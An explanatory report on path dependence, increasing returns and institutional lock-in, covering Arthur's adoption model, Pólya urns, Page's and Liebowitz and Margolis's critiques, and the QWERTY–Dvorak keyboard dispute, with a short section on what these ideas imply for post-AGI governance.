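# Path dependence, increasing returns and institutional lock-in, and what they imply for ideas about post-AGI governance

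## What path dependence, increasing returns and lock-in mean

A process is path dependent when earlier steps make further steps in the same direction more likely. The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur developed the idea in the 1980s, largely to explain how one technology can take over a market and keep it even if it isn't the best available. Political scientists then applied it to constitutions, welfare programmes and international bodies, and some writers now apply it to rules for artificial intelligence. They all ask when an early arrangement lasts because it came first rather than because it is good.

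### Three different claims

Calling an arrangement "locked in" can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is only that the arrangement persists. The second is that it persists because of its history, so a different start would have led to a different outcome. The third is that it is worse than an alternative people could actually have had.

Road rules show how persistence, path dependence and inefficiency differ. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random. Once one side gets well ahead by chance, everybody else has a strong reason to join it, and eventually all the cars keep to that side. A dog running into the road at the right moment might have tipped the outcome. The rule persists, and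 history explains which side won, but the islanders may or may not be worse off than they would have been on the other side. Arthur's point is that the winning side need not be the better one. Round wheels persist too, but almost any history would have led to them.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis sorted cases of path dependence by how much inefficiency they involve. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects that are costly to undo but do no harm. A man who parts his hair on the left on a whim may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known it would. In third-degree path dependence, people could have had something better and did not get it, or they could switch now for less than they would gain and still do not. This inefficiency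 is remediable, and Liebowitz and Margolis hold that only this kind of path dependence conflicts with standard economics.

Their definitions start with A₀, the set of options at time t₀, and a₀, the option that people take. The choice is "path efficient" if no other option in A₀ has a larger discounted net benefit, meaning benefits minus costs, with later ones counting for less. It is "ex ante path efficient" if no other option was *known* at t₀ to have a larger one. In a second-degree case, the choice is ex ante path efficient but turns out not to be path efficient. In a third-degree case, it is not even ex ante path efficient. The costs include coordination, so staying put is efficient if getting everyone to move together would take more money and trouble than the move is worth, even if people complain about staying.

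That is a demanding standard, and it may not be the right one for every purpose. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, accepts that remediability is probably what a policymaker should care about, but most social scientists want to know why a society went one way rather than another, even if nobody at the time could have done better. The economic historian Douglas Puffert adds that the three degrees don't account for conflicts over who wins. Two firms fighting to set a standard care a great deal about the outcome, even if the economy does equally well either way.

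Lock-in is a state that those inside it are very unlikely to leave, because they expect to lose more than they gain by leaving or because someone can block them. Such a state need not be bad; the drivers on Arthur's island are locked in, for example. Puffert says that David and Arthur reserve the word for a stable equilibrium, a state that no participant has reason to leave, so if the outcome is inefficient, it also can't be remedied. Liebowitz and Margolis use the word differently, and Puffert thinks the two camps have often argued past each other because one is mainly concerned with market failure and the other is not.

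### The broad sense and the narrow one

The term "path dependence" also has a looser meaning. David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, remarked that a decade after economists took up the slogan "history matters", its possible meanings were still not entirely clear. Pierson takes the broad meaning from William Sewell, a historian and social theorist, who requires only that earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones. In an example that Pierson borrows, a union that organises 40 per cent of its potential members is in a very different position if it used to organise 10 per cent than if it used to organise all of them. The union's past matters, but the example gives no reason to think that the union will stay at 40 per cent.

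In the broad sense, path dependence even includes cases where past choices lead people to choose differently. *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) gives the example of an exterminator who picks this year's method to kill the pests that survived last year's.

The narrow meaning comes from the political scientist Margaret Levi, for whom path dependence means that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high". She prefers to compare it to a tree rather than a path. A climber can move to another branch, and must if hers dies, but she tends to follow the one she started on. Pierson adopts this meaning and ties it to increasing returns, where an option's benefit relative to its rivals grows as more people adopt it or as they use it longer. Each step then makes the next step along the same path more likely.

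From here on, this report uses the term only in its narrow sense, which is the useful one for asking why arrangements last. The broad sense covers nearly any sequence of events, including those that reverse themselves. An investigator using the narrow sense knows to check whether the advantage of keeping an arrangement grows over time.

The narrow meaning has drawbacks. Page shows that on a wider definition increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. They aren't necessary because limits of space, money or time can also make today's options depend on yesterday's choices. Their insufficiency is a problem for the narrow meaning too, as an example in Arthur's own paper shows. If all adopters have the same tastes, the first one picks whichever technology already has the higher payoff, which raises its payoff for the second, and so on until it has the whole market.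 Returns increase at every step, yet an observer could have predicted the winner from the payoffs alone. In Arthur's adoption model, chance decides the outcome only when adopters have different tastes and arrive in an order nobody can foresee. So finding increasing returns does not settle whether an arrangement won because of its early history. Page also distinguishes a past that affects the outcome in each period from a past that affects where the process ends up in the long run, and evidence for the first is much easier to find.

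### Where increasing returns come from

Increasing returns are not universal. Arthur's counterexample is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as it spreads because the good dam sites run out. In later work, which Pierson summarises, Arthur named four features of a technology and its surroundings that make returns increase.

Large set-up costs are one source of increasing returns. A commuter who has bought an annual rail pass pays nothing extra for the next journey, so each journey lowers the average cost per journey. Someone who pays for both a pass and a car but uses each only half the time gets poor value from both. High set-up costs therefore give people a reason to pick one option and stick with it.

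There are also learning effects, where using an option improves it or makes its users more skilled. A guitarist with ten years' practice would be a beginner again at the piano. Arthur's example of an option improving is supersonic aircraft, which got better quickly once designers had experience of actual flights.

Coordination effects arise when an option is worth more to each user because others use it too, as with choosing which side of the road to drive on. They are especially strong when a technology needs matching equipment. For example, more cars make it worth opening more filling stations, which make owning a car more attractive.

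The last source is adaptive expectations, where people choose the option they expect to win and so help it win. Pierson's example is the voter who does not want to waste her vote. She may prefer a small party, but if she expects others to abandon it, she will too, and the party does as badly as everyone expected. This is close to a coordination effect, except that the voter responds to a forecast, which may be wrong when she makes it but come true because enough people act on it.

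These sources differ in how they keep people from switching. The guitarist can take up the piano whenever she decides it is worth the trouble, without anyone else's agreement. But a driver who changes sides alone risks being killed, so, as Arthur notes, small inducements to individual drivers would probably do nothing. A government that wanted to change the rule would need another method.

### Sunk costs and switching costs

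A sunk cost is past spending that nobody can recover. A rational person should ignore it and compare only the future costs and benefits of her options, since the money is gone whatever she chooses. Still, owners who keep using old equipment after better equipment appears are not necessarily making a mistake.

Suppose an old plant makes a unit of output for 60 in fuel and wages. A new design needs only 45, but it also has to earn back its construction cost of 30 per unit, so its full cost is 75. The owner keeps the old plant running because 60 is less than 75. The amount originally spent on building the old plant doesn't affect this decision, because the old plant only has to cover its running costs, while the new one must cover construction as well. This advantage lasts until the old plant wears out. Rebuilding it to the old design would then add a construction cost of, say, 30 per unit,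 for a total of 90, so the new design would be cheaper.

Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, because it lasts only as long as the equipment does. Liebowitz and Margolis class it as first-degree path dependence, the harmless kind. If an arrangement has outlived several generations of equipment, something else must be keeping it in place. Puffert points out that the standard railway gauge is still in use, although none of the early nineteenth-century equipment built to it is.

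Pierson objects to the term "sunk costs" for another reason. Political scientists often use it for the skills, relationships and identities that people build up around an institution. Economists use it for outlays that are irrelevant to present choices, but the point of path dependence is that earlier choices often *are* relevant. He prefers to describe these adaptations as investments that continue to bring benefits. An official who knows a tax code thoroughly is like the owner of the old plant. She can't recover the years she spent studying, but the knowledge is still useful to her, and under a new code she would have to study again before she was as productive.

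She would then face a switching cost, which is what someone must newly spend or give up to move to another option. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995), a short online essay, lists the costs of obtaining, installing and learning to use a technology. These costs lie in the future, so a rational chooser should count them. They can be large even where past spending was small. David's early articles, as Puffert summarises them, add that when the parts of a system must fit together, gradual change is impractical and rapid change requires many people to act together, which is itself expensive.

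### Vested interests and amendment rules

An arrangement can also last without increasing returns to the people who live under it. A vested interest is a group that gains from an existing arrangement and has the means to defend it. If a city caps the number of taxis, the licence holders have reason to fight for the cap, and they may succeed even though passengers gain nothing from the cap being old or widespread. Pierson treats political power as a source of persistence distinct from Arthur's four. He also thinks that power can reinforce itself when those who hold authority use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, turning a small early advantage into a large one. A vested interest that began without increasing returns may therefore produce a feedback of its own later.

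An amendment rule determines who must consent before an arrangement can change. Pierson's examples are the European Union's unanimity requirements and the several supermajorities needed to amend the United States Constitution. Designers sometimes make change difficult because they expect their rivals to hold power one day, or because they want to bind themselves. For example, a monarch who gives parliament control over taxation can no longer seize his subjects' earnings at will, and the economy may grow faster partly because the arrangement is hard to reverse.

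Such an amendment rule can still preserve something that almost everyone has stopped wanting. Under unanimity, a single objector can block a change even if the arrangement's benefits have been shrinking for decades. This is lock-in without path dependence in the narrow sense, since no earlier step has made the next one more attractive. To understand this kind of lock-in, one needs to know who can block a change and what they would accept in exchange for agreeing to it, whereas the test for coordination effects is how much each user would lose by being the only one to leave.

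### AGI and post-AGI governance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and post-AGI governance means the institutions and rules of a society that has AGI. Some writers fear that early ideas about those rules could become fixed before anyone understands the conditions they are meant for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, predicts something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, which would leave little time to correct a bad rule. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project grows into a de facto world government. A company's internal rules might then govern political power, though nobody designed or tested them for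 that. Such worries lie behind the view, which Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* describes as widely held, that people should avoid locking in consequential decisions before an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence. The same piece argues that waiting can also rule out some bargains, which are possible only while both sides are uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. *Radical Optionality* adds that governments need years to build the capacity to govern such a technology, so waiting for certainty may leave them unprepared. Much of the thinking is still at an early stage, and Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* calls its own proposals "just potential ideas".

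## How early chance can settle an outcome in Arthur's adoption model

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall considered an industry in which every firm's costs fall as it grows. One firm should end up with the whole market, but he could say only that it would be "whatever firm first gets a good start". According to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur*, Arthur saw in the 1980s that he could get further by following the market as it builds up, one random event at a time. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued his 1983 working paper, says it took six years and 14 rewrites to reach the journal article of 1989. According to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, that article now has more than 13,000 citations.

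### Drawing balls from an urn

The simplest process of this kind is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If the colours stand for two rival products, each red draw represents a customer choosing the red product, which makes the next customer more likely to choose it too.

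The red share jumps about at first and then settles. With 1,000 balls in the urn, adding one more changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share also doesn't tend to drift in either direction. When 60 per cent of the balls are red, a rise is more likely than a fall, but a fall would be larger, so the expected change is zero.

In four draws, the chance of three reds and then a black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. Page shows that a black followed by three reds has the same chance, and that every order of the same draws is equally likely. Three reds and one black can come in four orders, so their combined chance is 1/5. No reds, one red, two reds and four reds each have a chance of 1/5 too. After n draws, every possible number of reds has a chance of 1/(n + 1), so at the start a final share of around 5 per cent red is as likely as one of around 50 or 95.

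Early draws have far more influence than late ones. If the first ball is red, the expected final share of red rises from a half to two-thirds, whereas the hundredth draw changes it by less than one percentage point.

The Pólya urn is a special case because the chance of drawing red always equals red's current share. In 1983 Arthur and two mathematicians, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, published work on a generalised urn, in which the chance of adding a red ball can be some other function f(x) of the red share x. If f(x) is larger than x, the share tends to rise, and if it is smaller, the share tends to fall. The share settles where f(x) equals x, provided that it tends to return there after a small change in either direction.

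Suppose each newcomer asks three existing users at random which product they have and copies the majority. Then f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. When red's share is 60 per cent, a newcomer picks red with a chance of about 65 per cent, so red's share tends to rise. At 40 per cent the chance is about 35 per cent, so the share tends to fall. An even split also satisfies f(x) = x, but any accident that upsets it tends to grow, and the share heads for 0 or 100 per cent. If a fifth of newcomers toss a coin instead of asking anyone, the stable points move to about 15 and 85 per cent. Chance still determines which of these the market reaches, but the share can't settle anywhere else.

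### Two kinds of adopter

Arthur's adopters compare payoffs rather than copying one another. In the 1983 paper, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Each person keeps an old machine until it breaks down, then must immediately choose A or B and keep it for good. R-types naturally prefer A, and S-types prefer B. The two types are equally common and arrive in random order.

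Each option's payoff is a base value plus a gain for every earlier adopter. Suppose R-types value A at 10 and B at 8, S-types value A at 8 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.5 to it. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the next S-type gets 8 + 0.5n_A from A and 10 + 0.5n_B from B. She is better off with A when

0.5(n_A − n_B) > 10 − 8, or n_A − n_B > 4.

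In general, the lead has to exceed the difference in base values divided by the gain per adopter. At a lead of exactly 4, the S-type is indifferent, and in this example people break ties by following their own taste. At a lead of 5, she chooses A. R-types already preferred A, so everyone chooses it from then on and its lead keeps growing. The same happens in reverse if B gets 5 ahead.

Until then, the lead goes up by one whenever an R-type arrives and down by one whenever an S-type does. It is a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. Let E(x) be the number of further adopters to expect before lock-in when A leads by x. One more person arrives and moves the lead up or down with equal chance, so

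E(x) = 1 + ½[E(x + 1) + E(x − 1)], with E(5) = E(−5) = 0.

The solution is E(x) = 25 − x², so a market that starts level (x = 0) takes 25 adopters on average to lock. About half of such markets lock by the nineteenth adopter, but one in ten is still open after fifty.

If a market locks at the twenty-fifth adopter, 15 people have adopted A and 10 have adopted B. A's share is then 60 per cent, so an onlooker might well think the contest was still open.

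A's chance of winning from a lead of x is (x + 5)/10, so the first arrival alone moves it from 50 per cent to either 60 or 40. The order of arrival matters even when the number of each type is fixed. With ten R-types and ten S-types, A takes the market if the first five arrivals are all R-types, and B takes it if they are all S-types. If the two types alternate, neither option has won after all twenty have chosen.

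Now suppose that 60 per cent of arrivals are R-types. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, uses the standard "gambler's ruin" problem to find the chance that A wins, but there is a shorter way. Any sequence of arrivals that locks the market into A contains five more R-types than S-types, and swapping the two types gives a sequence that locks it into B. The first sequence is (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely as the second, so A wins about 88 per cent of the time. The other 12 per cent of the time, the market locks into the option that most people like less.

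Stronger increasing returns lock the market in sooner, before many newcomers have chosen according to their own tastes, so the majority's preferred technology is less likely to win. If each earlier adopter adds 1 rather than 0.5, a lead of 3 is enough for lock-in, which takes 9 adopters on average when the two types are equally common. When 60 per cent of adopters prefer one technology, it wins only 77 per cent of the time. With a gain of 0.25, lock-in requires a lead of 9, the corresponding average is 81 adopters, and the technology preferred by the same 60 per cent majority wins more than 97 per cent of the time.

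### Sensible choices that add up to a worse result

With equal numbers of each type, the outcome in this example affects who gains but not the total gain, because R-types lose 2 each if B wins and S-types lose 2 each if A wins. Arthur's 1989 article has another table, reproduced in Puffert's *Path Dependence*, for a case where everyone has the same tastes and one option is better in the long run.

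| Earlier adopters of the option | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and takes A, and so does everyone after that, since A keeps improving while B stays at 4. The ninety-first adopter gets 19 from A. If the first ninety had all chosen B, she would have got 31 from B. Over a hundred adopters, the payoffs from A total 1,495, against 1,885 if everyone had taken B, yet nobody made a mistake. For B to improve, the early adopters would have had to accept less, and they would have got nothing in return.

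Chance plays no part in this result because all the adopters are alike. An inferior option can therefore become locked in without any historical accident. An outcome that is settled by accident also need not be inferior on the whole.

### Arthur's four properties

Arthur attributed four properties to choice under increasing returns, defining them from the standpoint of an observer who knows everything about the market except when each person will choose. His "small events" are whatever this observer can't see. They need not be truly random, and someone with complete knowledge could predict the winner.

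The outcome is unpredictable if the observer cannot make forecasts of A's market share that get ever closer to the truth as the market grows. In the worked example, the observer can correctly give A a 50 per cent chance of winning, but a forecast that A will have half the market will be badly wrong.

Non-ergodicity means that early accidents don't average out. Two markets with the same tastes and technologies can end up with different market shares because people adopted the technologies in a different order. If the process were ergodic, an observer would expect both markets to end up with the same shares.

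Arthur uses "inflexibility" to mean that a small change in payoffs eventually stops having any effect. In the worked example, a subsidy on B must exceed 0.5 to win back the next S-type when A leads by 5, and 10.5 when A leads by 25. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep two such options in balance is on a "razor-edge", because small subsidies to the trailing option have no effect and large ones drive out the leader.

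The last property is possible inefficiency, which the crossing payoffs illustrate. They also show why Arthur thinks timing matters so much. A government that wanted B to win could compensate the first 20 adopters for choosing it, at a total cost of about 63, after which B would be worth as much as an untried A. If it waited until 90 people had chosen A, it would have to support about 50 adopters of B, at a cost of about 383. But to act early, the government would have to know that B was going to improve so much, and Arthur concedes that a technology's eventual returns can be hard to establish. He adds that exploring many unknown technologies has obvious costs too.

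### When the lock-in disappears

Under constant returns, where earlier adoptions don't change a technology's payoff, R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B. The lead still fluctuates, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of adopters. After 10,000 adopters it is about 100, which gives the leader 50.5 per cent of the market. Each technology's share therefore approaches a half, whatever the order of arrival.

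Diminishing returns limit the lead even more. If each earlier adopter of an option reduces its payoff by 0.5, R-types switch to B once A is 5 ahead, so the lead can never exceed 5 in either direction. Both options survive and their shares again approach a half. Small taxes and subsidies still affect people's choices, and Arthur shows that those choices are efficient by his definition. His example is cotton spinning, where two kinds of machine shared the market until the 1920s. One was more efficient but needed a narrow range of cotton grades, while the other handled a wider range, and manufacturers had access to different cotton.

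Increasing returns can also stop before they cause lock-in. Suppose that in the worked example each option stops improving after its fourth adopter. The most that A can then offer an S-type is 10, which she can always get from B, so both options keep their natural customers however far one gets ahead. A market locks in when the possible gain from other people's adoption is larger than the difference in taste. An investigator who finds that a product improved as it spread would still need to know how much it improved and how strongly people preferred the alternative.

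### Page's case against relying on increasing returns

Page uses two more urns to support his claim that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence in his wider sense. The urn meant to show that they are not necessary starts with one red, one maroon, one green and one brown ball. Drawing red adds a maroon ball, and drawing maroon adds a red one. The same rule links green and brown. Each draw makes the colour drawn less likely next time, which is the opposite of increasing returns. But painting the red balls maroon and the green ones brown turns the urn into a two-colour Pólya urn, whose final shares depend on the early draws.

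Page takes this as a model of institutions that favour one another without favouring more of themselves. But whether it lacks increasing returns depends on how finely one sorts the options, because each draw of red or maroon makes the two colours, taken together, more likely.

To show that increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence, he gives an example that starts with one maroon ball and two brown balls. Drawing a maroon ball adds one ball of each colour, while drawing a brown ball adds only brown balls, and more of them the later the draw comes. Both colours have increasing returns, because drawing either one raises its share. But brown's returns are so much larger that its share approaches 100 per cent in every run.

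Page thinks petrol cars would win even in a million reruns of history, although steam and electric cars also had increasing returns, partly because "you cannot carry electricity in a can". Arthur used the same case to argue the opposite. He thought petrol got its decisive lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead of steam cars, and he cited a 1970 NASA study which found that a steam engine for cars need not be heavier or cost more in fuel. Page's remark about the can is a good argument against the electric car of 1900, but steam cars also burned liquid fuel. To settle the question, we would need to know how good steam cars would have become with as many buyers and engineers as petrol cars had, and we can't learn that from what actually happened.

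Page also argues that an option's negative effect on its rivals often matters more than its positive effect on itself. He imagines five people, numbered 1 to 5, and a salesman who keeps offering them typewriters with one of two keyboard layouts at a price of 5. Person i values either layout at 2i, plus 2 for each typewriter of that layout already sold. Persons 3, 4 and 5 will buy one straight away, which raises its value enough for persons 2 and 1 to buy it too. These sales don't reduce the value of the other layout, so everyone eventually buys that one too by the same steps, whatever the order of sales.

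In a second version, each sale lowers the value of the other layout by 2 and leaves the value of the layout sold unchanged. If persons 5 and 4 both start with the first layout, person 3 buys it too and the second never sells. If person 5 starts with the first and person 4 with the second, the market ends up with one typewriter of the first layout and two of the second. History now matters, although no sale has made either layout more valuable. When Page combines this effect with one in which each sale raises the value of its own layout, the gain makes the result more extreme, but he regards the loss to the other layout as the cause.

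The first version works only because people can own both typewriters. Page acknowledges that if each person could buy only one, the order would matter again, and he counts that limit as a harm to the rival. Arthur's adopters face this limit, since each makes one choice and keeps it. Arthur's model therefore contains the exclusion Page has in mind, but in its assumptions rather than its payoffs.

Page extends the argument to public decisions, with a government that can't reverse a project after approving it. Suppose three projects each lose 5 on their own, but each pair approved adds 6. One project loses 5 and two lose 4 in total, so the government should wait until the third is proposed and then approve all three, for a gain of 3. When projects only help one another, a rule like this gives the best result after every proposal, whatever order they come in. It can fail when an approved project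 uses up a site that a better one would have needed.

The last test Page sets for claims about history is a theorem about processes with a finite number of possible states. If the chances of moving between states stay fixed, and every state can eventually lead to every other, the process has only one long-run pattern, wherever it starts. The theorem doesn't apply to Arthur's market, because a lead of 5 can never shrink back to 4. In a real market, people replace their machines and sometimes choose oddly, so a lead may be able to shrink. The starting point would then be irrelevant in the very long run, but reaching that point could easily take longer than anyone will go on using the technology.

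### What Arthur left out

Adopters in Arthur's model know what each option is worth today. They don't consider future adoption, and have no reason to, because the version they buy never changes and later adopters don't make it more valuable. But someone choosing a technical standard has to guess how many people will join later. Arthur expected such guesses, "even if founded on very little", to make markets lock in to one option still more easily.

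Foresight can also have the opposite effect. *Technology adoption in an OLG model with forward-looking agents* (2011) describes overlapping generations (OLG) of people who benefit from a technology throughout their lives, with payoffs that vary at random. Under these conditions, no technology can dominate in the long run. The outcome therefore depends on whether people look ahead, how long the benefits last and how people form their expectations. In practice, those expectations may be wrong. Puffert points out that A could win in the crossing example because buyers and suppliers believe that it will stay ahead.

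Arthur also assumed that nobody owned either technology, so anyone could use it and nobody could set its price. Puffert reports an objection from Liebowitz and Margolis that an owner of B would have a reason to sell below cost at first and recover the money later. In the crossing example, discounts totalling about 63 would be enough to get B started, and B would later be worth far more than A to each buyer.

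However, owners don't always get the better option adopted. Pérez and Ponce (2013), in *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology*, study a firm that has to disrupt its production to adopt a new technology and can only learn to use it by serving customers. A rival that expects to profit later can compete for those customers now and keep the firm from learning. Some technologies then fail even though adopting them would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Firms may also prefer technologies that pay sooner to ones that are worth more to society. The firm adopts more technologies when it is more exposed to competition, so the effect of ownership depends on the market in which the owners compete.

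Finally, Arthur's model assumes that both technologies are available from the start. Suppose that in the worked example a third option, C, arrives when A has 15 adopters and B has 10. C is worth 14 to everyone before anyone has adopted it, and it gains 0.5 per adopter like the others. Had it been available from the start, everyone would have chosen it. Now an R-type gets 17.5 from A and an S-type gets 15.5, so nobody chooses C, and A's advantage over it grows with each new adopter. Arthur thought that the most common real case fitted none of his models. In that case, people adopt a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. One of his examples was FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s.

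## The typewriter keyboard and the dispute over inefficient lock-in

The letters QWERTY begin the top row of the standard English keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that competition had pushed typewriter makers to standardise too early on "the wrong system", and that the market had kept them on it ever since. His critics accept that QWERTY has lasted but deny that it is worse than the alternatives, and some also deny that its history explains its survival.

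### How QWERTY arose, in David's account

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Each key on his machine swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist couldn't see what was printed. If two bars clashed and one stuck near the printing point, every later stroke printed the stuck bar's letter, and the typist found out only when she lifted the carriage. Sholes started with the keys in alphabetical order and spent years rearranging them to reduce the clashes. In 1873 his partner and financier, James Densmore, placed the manufacturing rights with the arms maker Remington, whose mechanics made the last changes to the layout.

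The machine cost $125 and sold badly. David thinks there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers had found ways to do without typebars, for instance by putting the type on a revolving sleeve. Two of them, Hammond and Blickensderfer, offered an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to write over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s American makers were converging on QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer it as an option.

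David's explanation starts with touch typing, which was introduced in the late 1880s and developed by its pioneers on Remington's keyboard. Typewriters and typists' memory of the layout then became parts of one system, a relationship David calls technical interrelatedness. A typewriter was more useful to an office that could hire people who already knew its layout, and a typist's training was more useful if many offices had machines with the layout she had learned.

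Economies of scale followed, because each office that bought a QWERTY machine improved the job prospects of QWERTY typists. More people then learned the layout, which made it easier for the next office with a QWERTY machine to find a typist. David treats successive learners' choices as draws from an urn, as in Arthur's model, where a small early lead can settle the outcome. Employers had little reason to train typists themselves, since a typist could take her training to another firm.

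His third cause is that investment in typing skill was hard to reverse. Typists couldn't easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could cheaply change the layout on newer machines, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

Makers whose typewriters had no typebars also began offering QWERTY, which is good evidence for this account. They had no jams to prevent and already had a layout they considered better, so they most likely offered QWERTY because their customers' typists knew it. But this explains only how QWERTY spread, and David also needed evidence that it was worse than other layouts.

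David found that evidence in the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard, which August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented with W. L. Dealey in 1936. Shipman, an advocate of the layout, explains that Dvorak put the vowels under the left hand and the consonants that usually go with them under the right, so the hands tend to alternate and one finger can move into position while another strikes. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

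### The Navy experiment

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that they could find virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Their 1996 article in *Reason* magazine, *Typing Errors*, retells the story and describes how hard it was to find the Navy's report. The Library of Congress and the National Archives couldn't produce a copy, but one turned up at an organisation called Dvorak International.

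In the experiment, 14 Navy typists retrained on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. They went from 32 words a minute on QWERTY to 56 on Dvorak after 83 hours, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and went from 29 words a minute to about 37, a gain of 28 per cent. According to This is True's *U.S. Navy Report on Dvorak*, a seller's description of a reprint, the comparison with standard-keyboard training comes from a supplement to the earlier report, so the QWERTY group may have been an afterthought.

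The ten-day claim roughly fits these speeds. A typist who gives up 83 hours of work and then types 75 per cent faster gains the equivalent of six hours' work in each eight-hour day, so she makes up the lost hours in about 14 days. The important question is how much of the 75 per cent gain came from the layout.

The Dvorak group could have improved a lot on any keyboard. Their starting speed was well below the Navy's standard of competence, although their average IQ was only two points below the norm and their dexterity was 15 points above it. The report doesn't include these scores for the QWERTY group. It also doesn't explain how the Navy chose either group or specify whether the QWERTY machines were newly overhauled, as the Dvorak machines were.

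The report also measured the two groups' gains differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but it compared the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four, because three QWERTY typists had scored zero on their first test. Averaging leaves out much of what the typists learned during those tests. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Given the zeros, averaging is arguably the better method, but a fair comparison would have used it for both groups.

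Dvorak was a lieutenant commander in the Navy during the war and its leading expert on time and motion studies. Earle Strong, who later ran a government test of the keyboard, said that Dvorak had conducted the 1944 experiment. Dvorak owned the patent and had already received at least $130,000 from the Carnegie Commission for his keyboard research. The Navy report names no authors. Its foreword mentions two earlier trials but describes them as "not truly fair tests". Even *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page that presents the layout's merits, concedes that the Navy experiments were at best biased.

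The study persuaded the Navy anyway. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that the Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters and that the Treasury blocked the order.

### Strong's test and the complaints about it

TIME's *GOODS & SERVICES* (December 1955) reported that the government would soon test a keyboard "supposed to boost the average typist's speed by 35%". The General Services Administration, which supplies federal offices, had commissioned Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, to run the test.

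Strong began by retraining ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day. They needed well over 25 days to get back to their old QWERTY speeds. He then added ten QWERTY typists of matching skill and trained both groups in parallel, each on its own layout. The Dvorak group improved more slowly and made more errors. Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of retraining, and advised it to give its typists more practice on QWERTY instead.

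This comparison was much better than the Navy's because it matched the groups and measured what an employer would want to know. But it was small, and its typists already had years of experience with QWERTY, so it doesn't show which layout a beginner should learn.

Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters also distrust Strong's test, mainly because they say he had opposed new keyboards before he ran it. They accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out facts about Strong while complaining about Dvorak's interests. If Strong had already opposed new keyboards, each side's favourite experiment came from someone with a stake or a settled opinion, so it makes sense to look at studies that neither man ran.

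| Study | Hours of retraining on Dvorak | Speed compared with old QWERTY speed | Parallel QWERTY training |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 83 | 75% faster | 18 typists, measured differently |
| Strong, 1956 | Over 100 | About equal | 10 matched typists |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 | 2.6% faster | None |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 | Up to 97.6% of old speed | None |

The two later studies match Strong's result on how long retraining takes. They can't confirm his finding that QWERTY typists improve faster with further practice, because neither had a QWERTY group. The Navy result is the outlier, perhaps partly because its typists started out so slow that they had little speed to recover.

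Studies that analyse hand and finger movements, rather than retraining people, also find small differences. Three that Liebowitz and Margolis cited in 1990 put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent. A few per cent would matter to somebody who types all day, but it is far less than the 20 to 40 per cent that David quoted from an Apple advertisement.

### Why remediability became the test

Under Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees of path dependence, the keyboard is a first-degree case if Remington's early lead only decided between equally good layouts. It is a second-degree case if another layout was better but nobody in the 1890s could have known that. It is a third-degree case only if people in the 1890s passed over a layout they could have known was better, or if switching today would bring a net benefit. In *QWERTY in the Long Run*, Langlois (2009) judges a later defence of David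 by the third-degree standard.

Liebowitz and Margolis read David as making the third-degree claim. They say he began with the modest observation that one thing leads to another and ended by blaming "decentralized decision making" for holding the industry to the wrong system. If retraining really paid for itself in ten days, employers were constantly passing up a gain.

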